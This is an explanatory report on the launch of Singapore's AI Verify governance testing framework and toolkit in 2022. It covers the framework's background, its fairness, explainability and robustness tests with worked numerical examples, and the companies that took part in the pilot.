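# AI Verify's Launch and Pilot in Singapore, 2022

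## From the Model AI Governance Framework to the 2022 launch

AI Verify is a voluntary framework and software toolkit that companies use to test their own artificial intelligence systems against governance principles such as fairness, explainability and human oversight. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which promotes and regulates the technology and media sectors, developed it with the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), the data protection regulator. Singapore's data protection act designates IMDA as the PDPC. Josephine Teo, then Minister for Communications and Information, announced AI Verify at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos on 25 May 2022. It was then a minimum viable product (MVP), a first version with just enough features for early users to test it and give feedback. Documents from that year write the name "A.I. Verify".

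A company that uses the toolkit runs computations on its model and data, records which governance documents it holds, and receives a report it can show to managers, customers or business partners. Using the toolkit is voluntary, as was following the written guidance that Singapore had issued some years earlier.

### The Model Framework

The Model AI Governance Framework (the Model Framework) was based on a June 2018 government discussion paper on AI and personal data. The first edition appeared at Davos in January 2019 and the second at Davos in January 2020. An advisory council helped shape the Model Framework. According to IMDA's *AI Governance Initiatives* (2020), the council's eleven members included leaders of companies that make or use AI and advocates of social and consumer interests.

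The second edition of the PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) has two guiding principles. Decisions made with the help of AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI should be "human-centric", meaning that its design and use should put people's well-being and safety first. The PDPC conceded that perfect explainability, transparency and fairness are impossible, and asked companies to come as close as they can.

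Most of the text explains how to put these principles into practice in four areas. For internal governance, a company should decide who is responsible for an AI system and train the staff who work with it. It should also decide how involved people should be in the system's decisions. For operations management, it should manage the data and the model, check for bias and retune the model regularly. For stakeholder communication, it should tell customers that it uses AI and give them a channel for feedback.

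The PDPC wrote the framework for companies that deploy AI at scale, and excluded those that merely update off-the-shelf software that includes AI. Companies could adopt whichever elements suited them. Those that followed the framework still had to comply with existing law and with the separate rules of sectors such as finance and health care.

The advice on human involvement gives a good idea of what all this meant for a company. The company starts with a decision that it wants an AI system to make or assist, and estimates how severe the harm from a wrong decision would be and how probable. Each estimate is either high or low, which gives a matrix of four boxes, and the position in the matrix helps the company choose among three arrangements:

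- **Human-in-the-loop:** the system only recommends, and nothing happens until a person acts. A doctor who consults software about possible diagnoses works this way.
- **Human-over-the-loop:** the system runs while a person supervises and can take over, as a driver does with satellite navigation.
- **Human-out-of-the-loop:** the system acts alone, and nobody can override it.

The PDPC's worked example is an online shop that wants to automate its food recommendations. The harm is recommending something the customer does not want, and its severity is low because the customer can ignore the recommendation. The probability of harm depends on how good the system is. The PDPC did not specify it, because the low severity was already enough to suggest a human-out-of-the-loop approach. The shop should then review that choice regularly.

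The PDPC acknowledged that this is an easy case, and the guidance gives less help with harder ones. The matrix has no numbers on its axes, because harm in a hospital differs from harm in a clothes shop. The PDPC also added other considerations, such as whether the harm is reversible and whether a person could usefully step in, which is hardly possible in high-speed trading. Two careful companies could therefore put the same system in different boxes and both truthfully claim to have followed the guidance.

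### A checklist and a book of examples

Two companions came out in 2020. The World Economic Forum's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020) is the Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organisations (ISAGO), a checklist that the Forum developed with the Singapore agencies and to which more than 60 organisations contributed. It opens with questions about why the company wants AI and then goes through the four areas. Its questions include whether the company assessed the probability or severity of harm to the people affected, and whether it then put the appropriate level of human involvement in place. Suggestions appear beside the questions, and most begin with the word "consider". The guide advises companies to leave out practices that do not apply and to keep a record of the rest.

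The other companion, PDPC's *Compendium of Use Cases*, describes organisations that had put the Model Framework into practice or already worked in similar ways. One of them is DBS, a Singapore bank whose system for detecting money laundering raised too many false alarms. DBS trained a model on about 8,000 past alerts, tested it on about 4,500 others, and then ran it in parallel with the old system on about 4,600 more. After consulting the matrix, the bank chose a human-over-the-loop approach, in which staff reviewed alerts when the model's confidence was low but not those it classified as false with high confidence.

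A reader can follow DBS's reasoning from this, but a customer or foreign regulator had no standard test to apply to the bank's model, and no way to compare the result with that of, say, HSBC's system for loan applications, which the same volume describes. The Model Framework mentioned audits of algorithms, but the PDPC reserved these for cases where a regulator requested one as part of a forensic investigation. When a company said it followed the guidance, outsiders therefore had to decide whether to believe it.

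*Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, the Singapore government's article for the OECD's AI policy site, says that "Voluntary self-assessment is a start" and that the industry now needed to show responsible use in a way that others could verify. AI Verify is also a voluntary self-assessment, but it calls for a different kind of evidence. Under ISAGO, companies answered questions. Under AI Verify, they would run computations or produce documents, and every company's report would take the same form.

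### Why Singapore moved to testing

The Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify*, an analysis by a data policy think tank, concludes that European plans to regulate AI influenced Singapore's thinking. It treats January 2020 as the turning point. On 17 January, a draft European Commission white paper leaked, drawing attention to the prospect of binding rules for AI. Singapore published the second edition of its voluntary framework four days later. The AI Act that the Commission later drafted was likely to reach companies outside Europe, including Singaporean ones.

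In the slides for *Singapore's Approach to Building Trustworthy AI*, Yeong, a senior officer of both IMDA and the PDPC, listed the European plan to require conformance assessments for high-risk systems, along with Chinese law on automated decisions. Yeong wrote that Singapore's response was meant to build consumer trust and help businesses meet international regulations and standards.

In public, ministers stressed consumer trust as the motive. Yeong's slides list the worries behind it: biased decisions, harm from systems that misbehave, and lack of recourse. The evidence for this motive is weaker, because the launch documents assert a demand for trustworthy AI without measuring it.

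Singapore's small size also mattered. The Future of Privacy Forum calls the country a likely "price-taker" in AI regulation, meaning that it has to accept rules written by larger powers. Its companies sell abroad and face more compliance work for each market that interprets fairness or transparency differently. A single test that corresponds to several foreign frameworks would save them some of that work. It could also attract companies to Singapore to have their AI tested, which would fit the national strategy of becoming a global AI hub.

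None of this led the government to legislate. It wanted AI investment and feared that heavy rules would drive it away. (Teo's view has moved since. By September 2026 she was suggesting that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's, as reported by Lee (2026), in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*.)

### Davos, 25 May 2022

The Ministry of Communications and Information, IMDA and the PDPC announced the launch in a joint release dated 26 May, *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022). By then, ten companies had tried the product or commented on it, including Amazon's cloud business and the Singapore start-up X0PA.AI. In IMDA's *Quotes from Industry and Partners*, a collection of endorsements, the head of DBS, Piyush Gupta, praised regulators for having "ambitiously moved beyond high-level principles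 and guidelines".

The release states that AI Verify checks a developer's claims about a system but does not define ethical standards, and that a completed test does not guarantee that the system is safe or free of bias. The ministry also invited organisations to join a pilot, in which they would get early access to the MVP, use its reports with their own stakeholders and help shape later versions.

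### Singapore, 1 June 2022

A week later Teo spoke at ATxAI, the AI conference within Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG), an annual technology event that IMDA organises with the events company Informa Tech. In *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the ATxAI Conference*, Teo (2022) said that she had launched AI Verify "last week at Davos". She repeated the invitation to join what she now called an "international pilot and testing community", and put more emphasis on what the participants might build together.

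In the MVP, a company declared its own performance benchmarks and tested against them, because IMDA had set no thresholds for acceptable results. Teo said that as more companies used the toolkit, they and the government could "crowd-source and co-develop benchmarks for acceptable levels of attainment". Law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners' note *Singapore launches AI Verify to promote transparency and invites organisations to pilot* (2022) lists the same task among the pilot's aims, in more modest terms: to "begin collating industry consensus" on metrics and thresholds. The other aims included trying the MVP on a wider range of AI systems and finding gaps in the testing tools that researchers could fill.

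The 2022 gathering was the second ATxSG and the first that people attended mainly in person. The Singapore Tourism Board's *Asia Tech x Singapore 2022 (ATxSG 2022)* calls it the "first-ever in-person edition". The first ATxSG took place from 13 to 16 July 2021. IMDA's *Inaugural Asia Tech x Singapore Event Convenes Leaders across Governments and Businesses* (2021) announced it for those dates as a hybrid event. The event merged two older ones, a government innovation week and Informa's ConnecTechAsia. Teo's speech also refers several times to what ministers had said "at this event last year".

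The main news of the day was the Digital Trust Centre, which IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022) puts ahead of AI Verify. The research centre, at Nanyang Technological University, had S$50 million in funding from IMDA and the National Research Foundation. Teo had promised the money a year before, but the centre was new. It would work on "trust technologies", which include ways of analysing data without exposing them and of evaluating whether an AI system can be trusted. IMDA gave it four tasks: doing research, working with companies to turn research into products, running a sandbox in which businesses could try out data sharing, and training 100 specialists.

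On the same day, IMDA signed an agreement with CEIMIA, a centre of expertise in Montreal, to develop privacy-preserving methods for data that move between organisations and across borders. The Digital Trust Centre was to be the implementing partner. Teo also signed an agreement with Brunei on digital cooperation and was due to launch a data-sharing system for supply chains that afternoon.

The centre became more important to AI than its original brief suggested. On 22 May 2024 it became Singapore's AI Safety Institute, according to NTU Singapore's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). IMDA is the lead agency and handles policy and foreign partners, while the centre does technical work with it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* describes tests of how models behave in languages other than English, as well as joint tests with the institute's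 Korean counterpart of whether AI agents leak data during routine tasks. AI Verify and the centre were part of the same announcement in 2022, and both now involve testing AI systems.

### How Singapore presented it

The ministry called AI Verify the "world's first AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit", and law firms and news sites repeated the phrase. It would be wrong if it meant that AI Verify was the first software for testing AI. Yeong's slides list IBM's Fairness 360, Google's What-If and Microsoft's Fairlearn, as well as start-ups such as Truera and Credo AI that sold governance tools. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the toolkit packages the IBM and Microsoft libraries for fairness, along with SHAP, which explains a model's outputs, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolkit, which tests how a model handles unexpected inputs. The ministry disclosed in the launch release that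 the toolkit bundled open-source solutions.

AI Verify's combination of features may have been new. A library such as Fairlearn deals with one property of a model and requires a data scientist to run it and interpret the output. AI Verify put several libraries behind one interface, added checks on a company's documents and procedures, tied both to a list of internationally accepted principles, and produced a report for people who do not write code. It also came from a government and was meant for any sector. But the same slides mention two related efforts, Veritas from Singapore's financial regulator and an ethics certification programme from the engineers' association IEEE. The ministry did not compare AI Verify with any of these tools or programmes, so "first" is best read as a claim about this package.

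The launch documents also repeat the phrase "objective and verifiable". The technical tests are objective in the sense that two people who run the same fairness metric on the same model and data should get the same number. But the company chose the benchmark. *Background on Singapore's AI Governance Work*, an annex to the launch release from MDDI (the ministry's current initials), lists this freedom among the product's advantages. The company also ran the test itself, on its own premises, so that its data and model stayed private. A recipient of the report could compare the claim with the result, but could not tell from the report whether the company had tested the same system it sold.

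IMDA regarded this arrangement as provisional. Yeong's slides describe working towards independent testing, and the article for the OECD describes a future role for outside testing firms and for bodies to certify their reports. IMDA did not announce an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms until October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026).

Launching AI Verify unfinished made some sense, although it fits poorly with calling the product a world first. Methods for testing AI were immature, and IMDA could hardly set thresholds before it had seen results from real systems, which the pilot was a way to get. Companies received early access and some influence over the tool, and IMDA learned what they could measure and what levels they considered acceptable. By the time of Yeong's slides, more than 40 companies had expressed interest.

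The ministry also hoped to use that information abroad, by bringing benchmarks from the pilot to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the committee through which the two main international standards bodies write standards for AI. Singapore is a member, and although a small country has little power to impose a standard, it can contribute data that others lack. The ministry was also working with the US Department of Commerce to make the two countries' frameworks compatible. To that end, IMDA later published a crosswalk, a table of correspondences, between AI Verify and the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the department's standards agency. JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a legal tracker, also records a mapping to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Companies can use these to see which of their AI Verify checks correspond to which foreign requirements, though foreign regulators and customers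 still decide whether to accept the results.

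## What the first version of AI Verify tested, and how

Companies had to register for the pilot to get the MVP, because IMDA did not yet offer the software to the public. They then downloaded the toolkit and ran it on their own computers. In *An Exploration of AI Evaluation Regimes in Singapore and Worldwide (Part 1)*, Lai, Lim and colleagues (2024) describe a suite of open-source testing tools in a Docker container, a package that holds a program together with everything it needs to run. The container spared engineers the work of getting several separately maintained libraries to run side by side.

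### One assessment, from input to report

The company first loaded its model through a web interface. The interface was part of the company's own installation, and every test ran there too, so the company did not have to send its model to IMDA. Yeong gave commercial sensitivity as a reason for this design, since a model can be a trade secret. The Future of Privacy Forum also mentions the risk of accidentally revealing code or training data. In lending or hiring, the test data are likely to be records about real people, which a company may not be free to pass on. The drawback was that IMDA saw the results only if a company chose to share them.

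The company also had to supply data. IMDA's slides in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Singapore's Approach to AI Governance* (2023), which describe the toolkit a year and a half after the launch, list three files: the model, a testing dataset and a "ground truth" dataset with the correct answers. For a loan model, the two datasets might be the details of past borrowers and a record of who repaid. The tests are "black-box", meaning the software feeds inputs to the model and examines the outputs without looking at how the model works inside. IMDA compares them to a penetration test in cybersecurity and intends them for finished models.

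The company then chose its tests and named the sensitive attributes, such as gender, that the fairness test should use. For each process check, it also recorded whether it had the documents specified in the framework. Finally, the toolkit produced a summary report with the test results, guidance on interpreting them, and a list of which documents the company had.

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) shows what a finished report looks like, though it uses a later version of the toolkit than the MVP. The foundation is a non-profit subsidiary that IMDA set up in June 2023, when it made the toolkit open source. The 71-page sample covers a mock credit-risk model at a fictional "ABC Company". The company answers each process check "Yes", "No" or "Not Applicable", and "Yes" means that documentary evidence exists. A company could answer "Yes" whether its risk assessment was careful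 or perfunctory, and a reader would have to ask for the documents to find out which.

### Eight principles out of eleven

The list of principles changed during development. PDPC's *Developing the MVP for AI Governance Testing Framework* (2021) has twelve principles in four areas. By the launch, IMDA and the PDPC had cut the principles to eleven by merging repeatability with reproducibility, and had increased the areas to five "pillars" by giving transparency its own. They took the principles from international frameworks, including those of the EU and the OECD.

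The MVP assessed eight of the eleven. All eight had process checks, and three also had technical tests.

| Pillar | Principle | Technical test in the MVP | Evidence for the process checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency on the use of AI | Transparency | None | Information for affected people about the system's intended use, limitations and risks |
| Understanding how a model reaches a decision | Explainability | Which factors contribute to the model's output | Reasons for choosing this model |
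| | Repeatability and reproducibility | None | Records of where the model and data came from |
| Safety and resilience | Safety | None | Risk assessments and measures against known risks |
| | Security | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| | Robustness | Whether the model still performs well on unexpected inputs | A review of what could affect performance, including attacks |
| Fairness | Fairness | Whether results are biased by sensitive attributes, judged against ground truth | A strategy for choosing fairness metrics, and sensitive attributes that fit the law and company values |
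| | Data governance | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| Management and oversight | Accountability | None | Clear internal responsibility for the system |
| | Human agency and oversight | None | A design that lets people make decisions or take control |
| | Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | Not assessed | Not assessed |

According to MDDI's launch annex, IMDA wanted to cover at least one principle from each pillar and needed open-source tools or established methods for testing them. It left out two principles to avoid duplicating existing certification in cybersecurity and data governance. The annex includes no specific reason for omitting inclusive growth, though it is hard to see how software could measure whether a model benefits the planet.

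AI Verify assessed five of the eight principles from documents alone. The check on human oversight used the Model Framework's three arrangements for human involvement. The computational tests were new, but they covered only the other three principles.

### From a principle to a measurement

A principle such as explainability is too vague to test, so the testing framework breaks each principle down in stages into a definition, testable criteria, a testing process, metrics and thresholds. The PDPC had set out these stages in its 2021 paper.

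Explainability is roughly the ability to assess what led to a system's decision, as well as the system's overall behaviour and implications. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, two testable criteria follow from this definition. The developer can run explainability methods that help users understand what drives the model. The developer can also show that it prefers models that can explain their decisions or that people can interpret without extra tools.

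Each criterion has its own testing process for establishing whether the company has met it. For the first criterion, the company calculates how much each input contributed to the model's output. For the second, it documents why it chose the model, including the risks and trade-offs it considered.

A metric is what the company measures or shows after those steps. Here it would be the list of contributing inputs from a tool such as SHAP and the documented evaluation of the candidate models.

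The MVP left it to each company to set thresholds, the values that count as good enough. The PDPC had written in 2021 that thresholds "often do not exist", whether from industry or regulators, because AI was changing so fast. It is not obvious what form a threshold for explainability would take. A regulator could, for example, require a lender to disclose the five most important inputs, but a customer might not understand them. Numerical thresholds are easier to define for accuracy and fairness, though people would still have to agree on the numbers.

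### What the libraries compute

SHAP divides the credit for a single prediction among the model's input variables, called features. The method comes from cooperative game theory, which uses Shapley values to divide a payment among players who earned it together.

For example, a credit model might use two features, income and loan amount. Its average prediction is a 30% risk of default, and it predicts 40% for one applicant. Given only this applicant's income, it would predict 20%; given only the loan amount, 45%. When income is added first, it lowers the prediction by 10 percentage points, and the loan amount then raises it by 20. When the loan amount is added first, it raises the prediction by 15 points, and income then lowers it by 5. SHAP averages each feature's effect over the two orders, so income contributes −7.5 points and the loan amount +17.5. These add up to the 10-point difference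 between this applicant's prediction and the average. With many features there are far too many orders to try, so the software usually estimates the result.

To describe the model as a whole, the toolkit combines the sizes of these contributions across all predictions and ranks the features. In the AI Verify Foundation's sample report, the ranking for the mock credit model includes gender and race. The advice below the ranking covers how much of the list the company should share with stakeholders. It doesn't address whether a lender should use race at all, which is left to the reader or the law.

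For robustness, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox alters the test data to try to make the model err, and the toolkit compares the model's accuracy on the original and altered data. The AI Verify Foundation's later *AIVT 2.0 Features* specifies a "boundary attack" for tabular data. This attack starts with an input that the model classifies differently from the original and moves it step by step towards the original, keeping it just across the model's decision boundary. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works as a black-box test. For images, the later toolkit applies corruptions such as blur.

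The mock credit model's accuracy fell from 50% to 26% under a deliberate attack, but that is only one kind of unexpected input. A recession that changes who applies for loans may be a greater risk to a lender, and a model that withstood the attack could still fail then.

The two fairness libraries, IBM's AIF360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn, both compare groups, an approach that Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* calls "group fairness". The user specifies a sensitive feature, which divides people into groups, and the software calculates how far the model's results differ between those groups. According to *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), such toolkits usually also include algorithms for reducing the bias they find.

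*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) lists three of AIF360's metrics. Statistical parity difference is the gap between two groups' selection rates, the shares of people who get the favourable result. Disparate impact is the ratio of those rates. Equal opportunity difference is the gap between the groups' true positive rates, the shares of people who got the favourable result among those who deserved it. A model can look fair on one of these metrics and unfair on another.

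### Choosing a fairness metric

IBM Research's *Introducing AI Fairness 360* acknowledged that users might find it confusing to choose metrics that suited their case. AI Verify addressed this problem with a "guided fairness tree", a series of questions that leads to a metric. The MVP already had one, but the details here come from the open-source documentation, where the AI Verify Foundation says it adapted the tree from Aequitas, an existing tool for auditing bias.

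The user first enters the sensitive feature, the benefit that the model helps to allocate (a low interest rate, for instance), and names for the people who should and should not receive it. The tree then has three questions:

1. Does fairness in this case mean equal representation, or is it about the model's correct or wrong predictions?
2. Whose treatment matters most? The user might worry about qualified people who miss out, for example, or about unqualified people who benefit.
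3. Does the final decision depend heavily on the model?

The user also documents the reasons for the answers. In the foundation's example, an employer uses a model to predict who will get a job. The employer cares most about correct predictions and about qualified candidates receiving offers, and a person takes part in the final decision. The tree leads the employer to compare true positive rates.

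Invented numbers show how much depends on those answers. Suppose that a model shortlists job applicants from two groups of 100:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified applicants shortlisted | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified applicants shortlisted | 5 | 8 |
| True positive rate (share of the qualified who are shortlisted) | 80% | 80% |
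| False positive rate (share of the unqualified who are shortlisted) | 10% | 10% |
| Selection rate (share of all applicants who are shortlisted) | 45% | 24% |
| Share of the shortlist who are qualified | 89% | 67% |

An employer who followed the foundation's example would find no gap, because qualified applicants in both groups have an 80% chance of being shortlisted. An employer who chose equal representation would compare selection rates and find that Group B's is 0.53 times Group A's. An employer who cared whether shortlisted applicants were qualified would find that a third of those from Group B are not, compared with a ninth of those from Group A.

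All three calculations are correct. The selection rate equals the true positive rate times the qualified share of the group, plus the false positive rate times the unqualified share. When both groups have the same true and false positive rates, the gap between their selection rates is therefore

(true positive rate − false positive rate) × (difference in qualified shares) = (0.80 − 0.10) × (0.50 − 0.20) = 0.21.

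This is zero only if the groups have the same share of qualified people or the model is no better than chance. To shortlist 45 people from Group B as well, the employer would have to include at least 25 unqualified people. The employer has to decide which kind of equality it wants, and more testing will not settle that.

The word "qualified" is also a problem, because it depends on ground truth data that the employer supplies. If past managers underrated people in Group B, the real number of qualified applicants may be 35, and the equal true positive rates would reflect the managers' prejudice as much as the model's fairness. The fairness test cannot detect this, though a process check on where the data came from might.

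Without a threshold, a ratio of 0.53 was neither a pass nor a fail. The tree did, however, provide a record of the employer's choice of metric and its reasons. If the employer published these with the result, an outsider could at least dispute them. The guide's table of metrics swaps the definitions of the false positive and false negative rates, so a user who relied on it might compare the wrong errors.

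### What the MVP could not test

The technical tests worked only on supervised models, which learn from examples with known answers. MDDI's launch annex lists binary classification models, which choose between two outcomes such as "repay" and "default", and regression models, which predict a number such as a price. The models had to be built with a common framework such as scikit-learn, TensorFlow or XGBoost. The toolkit handled tables of data and had limited support for images.

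Other restrictions were more practical. Robustness tests did not yet work on regression models. Companies had to import the whole model through the web interface, which limited its size to about two gigabytes. According to the annex, AI "pipelines" might not work either. This mattered because companies often clean and transform data in several steps before it reaches the model, and the result the customer gets depends on all of them.

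AI Verify launched six months before ChatGPT, and its fairness, explainability and robustness tests could not be run on generative AI. They required models with a fixed set of input features and one correct answer per case, and a chatbot answering open questions has neither. A company could still answer many of the process checks for a chatbot.

The launch disclaimers about ethical standards and safety applied to every completed assessment. In the 2023 slides in ISO/IEC JTC 1's collection, IMDA added that AI Verify does not define "pass/fail" or certify systems.

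The first results in the AI Verify Foundation's sample report are "Tests successfully run: 3/3". This means that the software finished all three tests, including the one in which the model lost about half its accuracy, but a hurried reader could mistake it for a perfect score. The same sample has 29 process checks marked "No".

### What the 2023 release added

The toolkit became open source on 7 June 2023, so anyone could download it, inspect the code or write plug-ins with new tests and report formats. It was still officially an MVP, which is one reason descriptions of "the MVP" do not always agree.

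The main change to the framework extended process checks to all eleven principles, as iTnews Asia's *IMDA sets up AI Verify Foundation* reported. The three principles with technical tests stayed the same. The sample report has 85 process checks, including 15 for repeatability and reproducibility, 14 for security, and one for explainability.

The range of models the toolkit could test also grew. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit* adds multiclass classification, where a model chooses among more than two outcomes, but still excludes generative AI. The AI Verify Foundation later let companies connect the toolkit to a model on their own server instead of uploading a file. This removed the size limit and let companies test models from other software frameworks, though only on tabular data.

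The order of work also changed, or at least the documentation now describes it differently. In AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works*, the user begins by designing the report, which determines the tests to run and the files to supply. A company can use a standard template or pick the charts it wants. To stop companies from presenting a selective version as an AI Verify report, the foundation's sample states that only unmodified reports that follow the testing framework qualify.

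The release did not include thresholds. In the sample, the foundation describes the mock model's loss of accuracy as large and suggests remedies, but does not specify how big a loss would be acceptable. On fairness, it recommends no further action if the company considers the gap "negligible and acceptable". The framework had a major revision in 2025 to cover generative AI. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* now lists its elements as principles, outcomes, processes and evidence, and no longer lists the thresholds that the PDPC hoped to develop in 2021.

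## The pilot companies and what they found

Two groups of companies worked with AI Verify before it became open source in June 2023. Ten helped IMDA develop it before the Davos launch, and others joined the international pilot of the MVP afterwards. Later accounts often merge the two groups. For example, AI Verify Foundation's *Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence (ATxAI) 2023*, a recap of the conference at which the pilot ended, lists Singapore Airlines among the companies that piloted the MVP, although the airline had started its tests before the MVP came out.

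### The ten companies named at launch

The Ministry of Communications and Information said ten companies had "tested and/or provided feedback" but did not specify which had done which. It counted NCS, an IT services company in the Singtel group, and the Land Transport Authority together as one. The statements IMDA collected from all of them for the launch and case studies from later years make it possible to tell which companies tested and which only gave feedback.

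| Company | Its own description of its part, May 2022 | Test on public record |
|---|---|---|
| NCS, with the Land Transport Authority | Tested the alpha software on a transport project | Yes |
| X0PA.AI | Worked on the testing toolkit with IMDA | Yes |
| Singapore Airlines | Contributed its expertise in data science and AI | Yes |
| DBS Bank | Helped with "developing and testing" IMDA's approaches over the years | Unclear, as DBS named no system |
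| AWS | Contributed to the framework and toolkit | None |
| Google | Contributed to the MVP and to the government's advisory council | None |
| Standard Chartered | Supported the framework | None |
| Meta | Welcomed the framework and looked forward to more collaboration | None |
| Microsoft | Praised the government's leadership | None |
| UCARE.AI | Called the framework a foundation for companies to test their AI | None |

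There is evidence that three companies tested AI Verify before its launch, though the number is commonly given as ten. Some of the others may have run tests without disclosing them, which the toolkit's design allowed. The AI Verify Foundation now includes another company, Basis.AI, among those that IMDA consulted, but does not describe what it did.

Four of the ten companies took part in an industry showcase at ATxAI on 1 June 2022. Asia Tech x Singapore's programme, *ATxAI 2022* (2022), lists a public policy manager from Meta, a head of legal and compliance from DBS, a head of data risk from Standard Chartered and X0PA's director of data science. Only X0PA has a documented test. The lawyer Sarah Cameron wrote in Pinsent Masons' *Singapore launches world's first AI testing framework and toolkit* that companies which had "piloted" the toolkit gave positive feedback at the conference. The public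 invitation to the pilot was then only a week old, so the speakers must have been describing work they did before the launch.

### Three early trials

NCS tested an alpha version, an early and incomplete build, in April 2022. The Land Transport Authority confirmed that the test involved a joint project with NCS and said it was at a "nascent stage" of exploring AI. Neither organisation disclosed what the system did, what kind of model it used or how it performed. The launch was a month away, so IMDA had little time to act on anything NCS found.

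X0PA sells software that helps employers find, screen and interview job candidates. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Minimising Biases in Hiring*, the company tested a model that predicts which candidates will make the shortlist for a job. The model uses gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting some of the errors of the earlier ones. IMDA had designed the toolkit's technical tests for supervised models like this one.

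X0PA spent about two weeks learning what the toolkit did, what inputs it needed and what its outputs meant. The company then built a pipeline that converted its data into AI Verify's standard format, so it could repeat the bias checks at any time. It reported no major difficulties and was still using the toolkit when the foundation wrote up the case. X0PA found that fairness metrics helped it see where bias might arise and choose which features to use in training.

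X0PA came closer than any other early company to describing a technical test that changed a model, but the foundation names no metric or groups and gives no figures from before or after a change. X0PA may have removed a feature that put women at a disadvantage, or it may only have concluded that the metrics would help with such decisions. Any result would also depend on X0PA's ground truth, which may have come from recruiters' past shortlists.

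Singapore Airlines chose Joey, a chatbot it introduced in April 2021 that answers employees' questions about human resources. Joey uses a language model to find and rank relevant documents and frequently asked questions. The toolkit did not support this type of model, according to AI Verify Foundation's *From beta testing to success*, so the airline used the testing framework instead and went through the process checks where it could.

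Even so, the work took a substantial amount of time. Staff had to learn how AI Verify organised its principles and criteria, work out how these applied to tests and process checks, set up an environment for testing and document the findings. Afterwards the airline made three changes:

- It added checks against the relevant principles at several stages of its AI development process.
- It improved its model card, a short document that describes a model's purpose, performance and limits, and added a visual aid to quantify how well a model could be explained.
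- It continued to teach staff about responsible AI.

The airline thus changed how it develops AI with no reported technical result for Joey, which is some evidence that the process checks are more than paperwork. But the checks don't measure how often Joey retrieved the right policy when, for example, an employee asked about parental leave. The airline also has a newer search assistant, which uses a language model to write answers from retrieved documents. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify users* lists a test of that assistant by Resaro, a testing company, in partnership with IMDA.

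### The international pilot

The pilot had five aims, which Rahmat Lim & Partners set out in June 2022:

1. Confirm that companies could use the MVP on a wider range of AI systems.
2. Find out where testing tools needed more research, and bring in research institutions and technology suppliers to do it.
3. Begin to collect an industry consensus on acceptable performance, in terms of metrics and thresholds.
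4. Begin to collect best practices for building trustworthy AI.
5. Explore compatibility with the testing frameworks of other owners and developers.

IMDA also planned to bring the participants together. The government's article for the OECD, *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, describes a testing community of regulators, AI developers and technology suppliers. Companies would discuss policy with regulators at roundtables, and participants in workshops for particular industries would try to agree on benchmarks. Setting benchmarks by industry made sense because an error rate that is acceptable for film recommendations would be far too high for a cancer test.

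IBM joined the pilot with a credit risk use case. Its regional technology chief for data and AI, Anup Kumar, described the experience at ATxAI in June 2023. Mah (2023) quotes him in *Singapore Doubles Down on Responsible AI* as saying that the company simply deployed the Docker container and had an evaluation report "in the first 15 minutes". Kumar found the documentation clear about which models the toolkit supported, but wanted the toolkit to support more.

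IBM's written feedback was more reserved. The company suggested in AI Verify Foundation's *IBM's Journey Towards Responsible AI Adoption with AI Verify* that all three technical tests could benefit from international work, because the science behind them was young.

The 15 minutes at IBM and the two weeks at X0PA are the only figures for effort in these accounts. IBM timed the software, while X0PA counted the time it took to understand it. IBM also had an advantage because the toolkit contained several of its own open-source tools, and Kumar compared using it to "eating your recipe". Neither figure appears to include gathering documents for the process checks, which may well be the slowest part in a large company.

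The Swiss bank UBS tried the MVP on an internal model that predicts income, and used it to review how the bank develops AI. Helen Wang, an analyst who validates AI models at UBS, said the process checklist was comprehensive and relevant, and that even non-technical users found the toolkit easy to use. The published remarks cover the quality of the toolkit's report, including its definitions and illustrations of possible bias, but not whether UBS's model was biased.

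STRIDES Digital, the business arm of the Singapore transport company SMRT, took part in June 2023 with a business partner. The AI Verify Foundation describes a model that uses location and time to estimate how busy electric vehicle charging points will be. It produces probabilities, which STRIDES converts into crowd levels for drivers, charging companies and vehicle fleets. The usual fairness test hardly applies because charging points have no attributes such as gender or race, although STRIDES could have compared the model's accuracy across neighbourhoods. The company valued the framework as a guide to setting out a system's objectives and risks. The foundation's account includes no test results.

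The AI Verify Foundation's list of users includes a Dell case called "Building Fairer and More Explainable Solutions with AI Verify", which suggests the company used the fairness and explainability tests. The entry describes Dell's business but does not identify the system, the metrics or the outcome.

### How many companies took part

By June 2023 AI Verify had "attracted the interest of over 50 local and multinational companies", according to the official release, which Microsoft reposted as *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation*. The release names IBM, Dell, Hitachi and UBS. A parliamentary answer from April 2023, reproduced in the Leader of the Opposition's *Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence Governance in Singapore* (2023), gives the figure as over 500. The official text of the answer refers readers to a written correction at that point, so the figure of 50 is the one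 to use.

Interest is also a loose measure, since a company could express it by registering, downloading the software or perhaps just asking about it. IMDA does not seem to have published the number of companies that completed a test. Public sources identify IBM, UBS, STRIDES and probably Dell as having done so.

### Open source and the AI Verify Foundation

The pilot ended on 7 June 2023, when Teo announced the AI Verify Foundation at ATxAI and the toolkit became open source. Companies wanted support for more kinds of models, and IMDA could not write every test itself. The foundation hoped outside developers would help write tests and extend AI Verify to generative AI.

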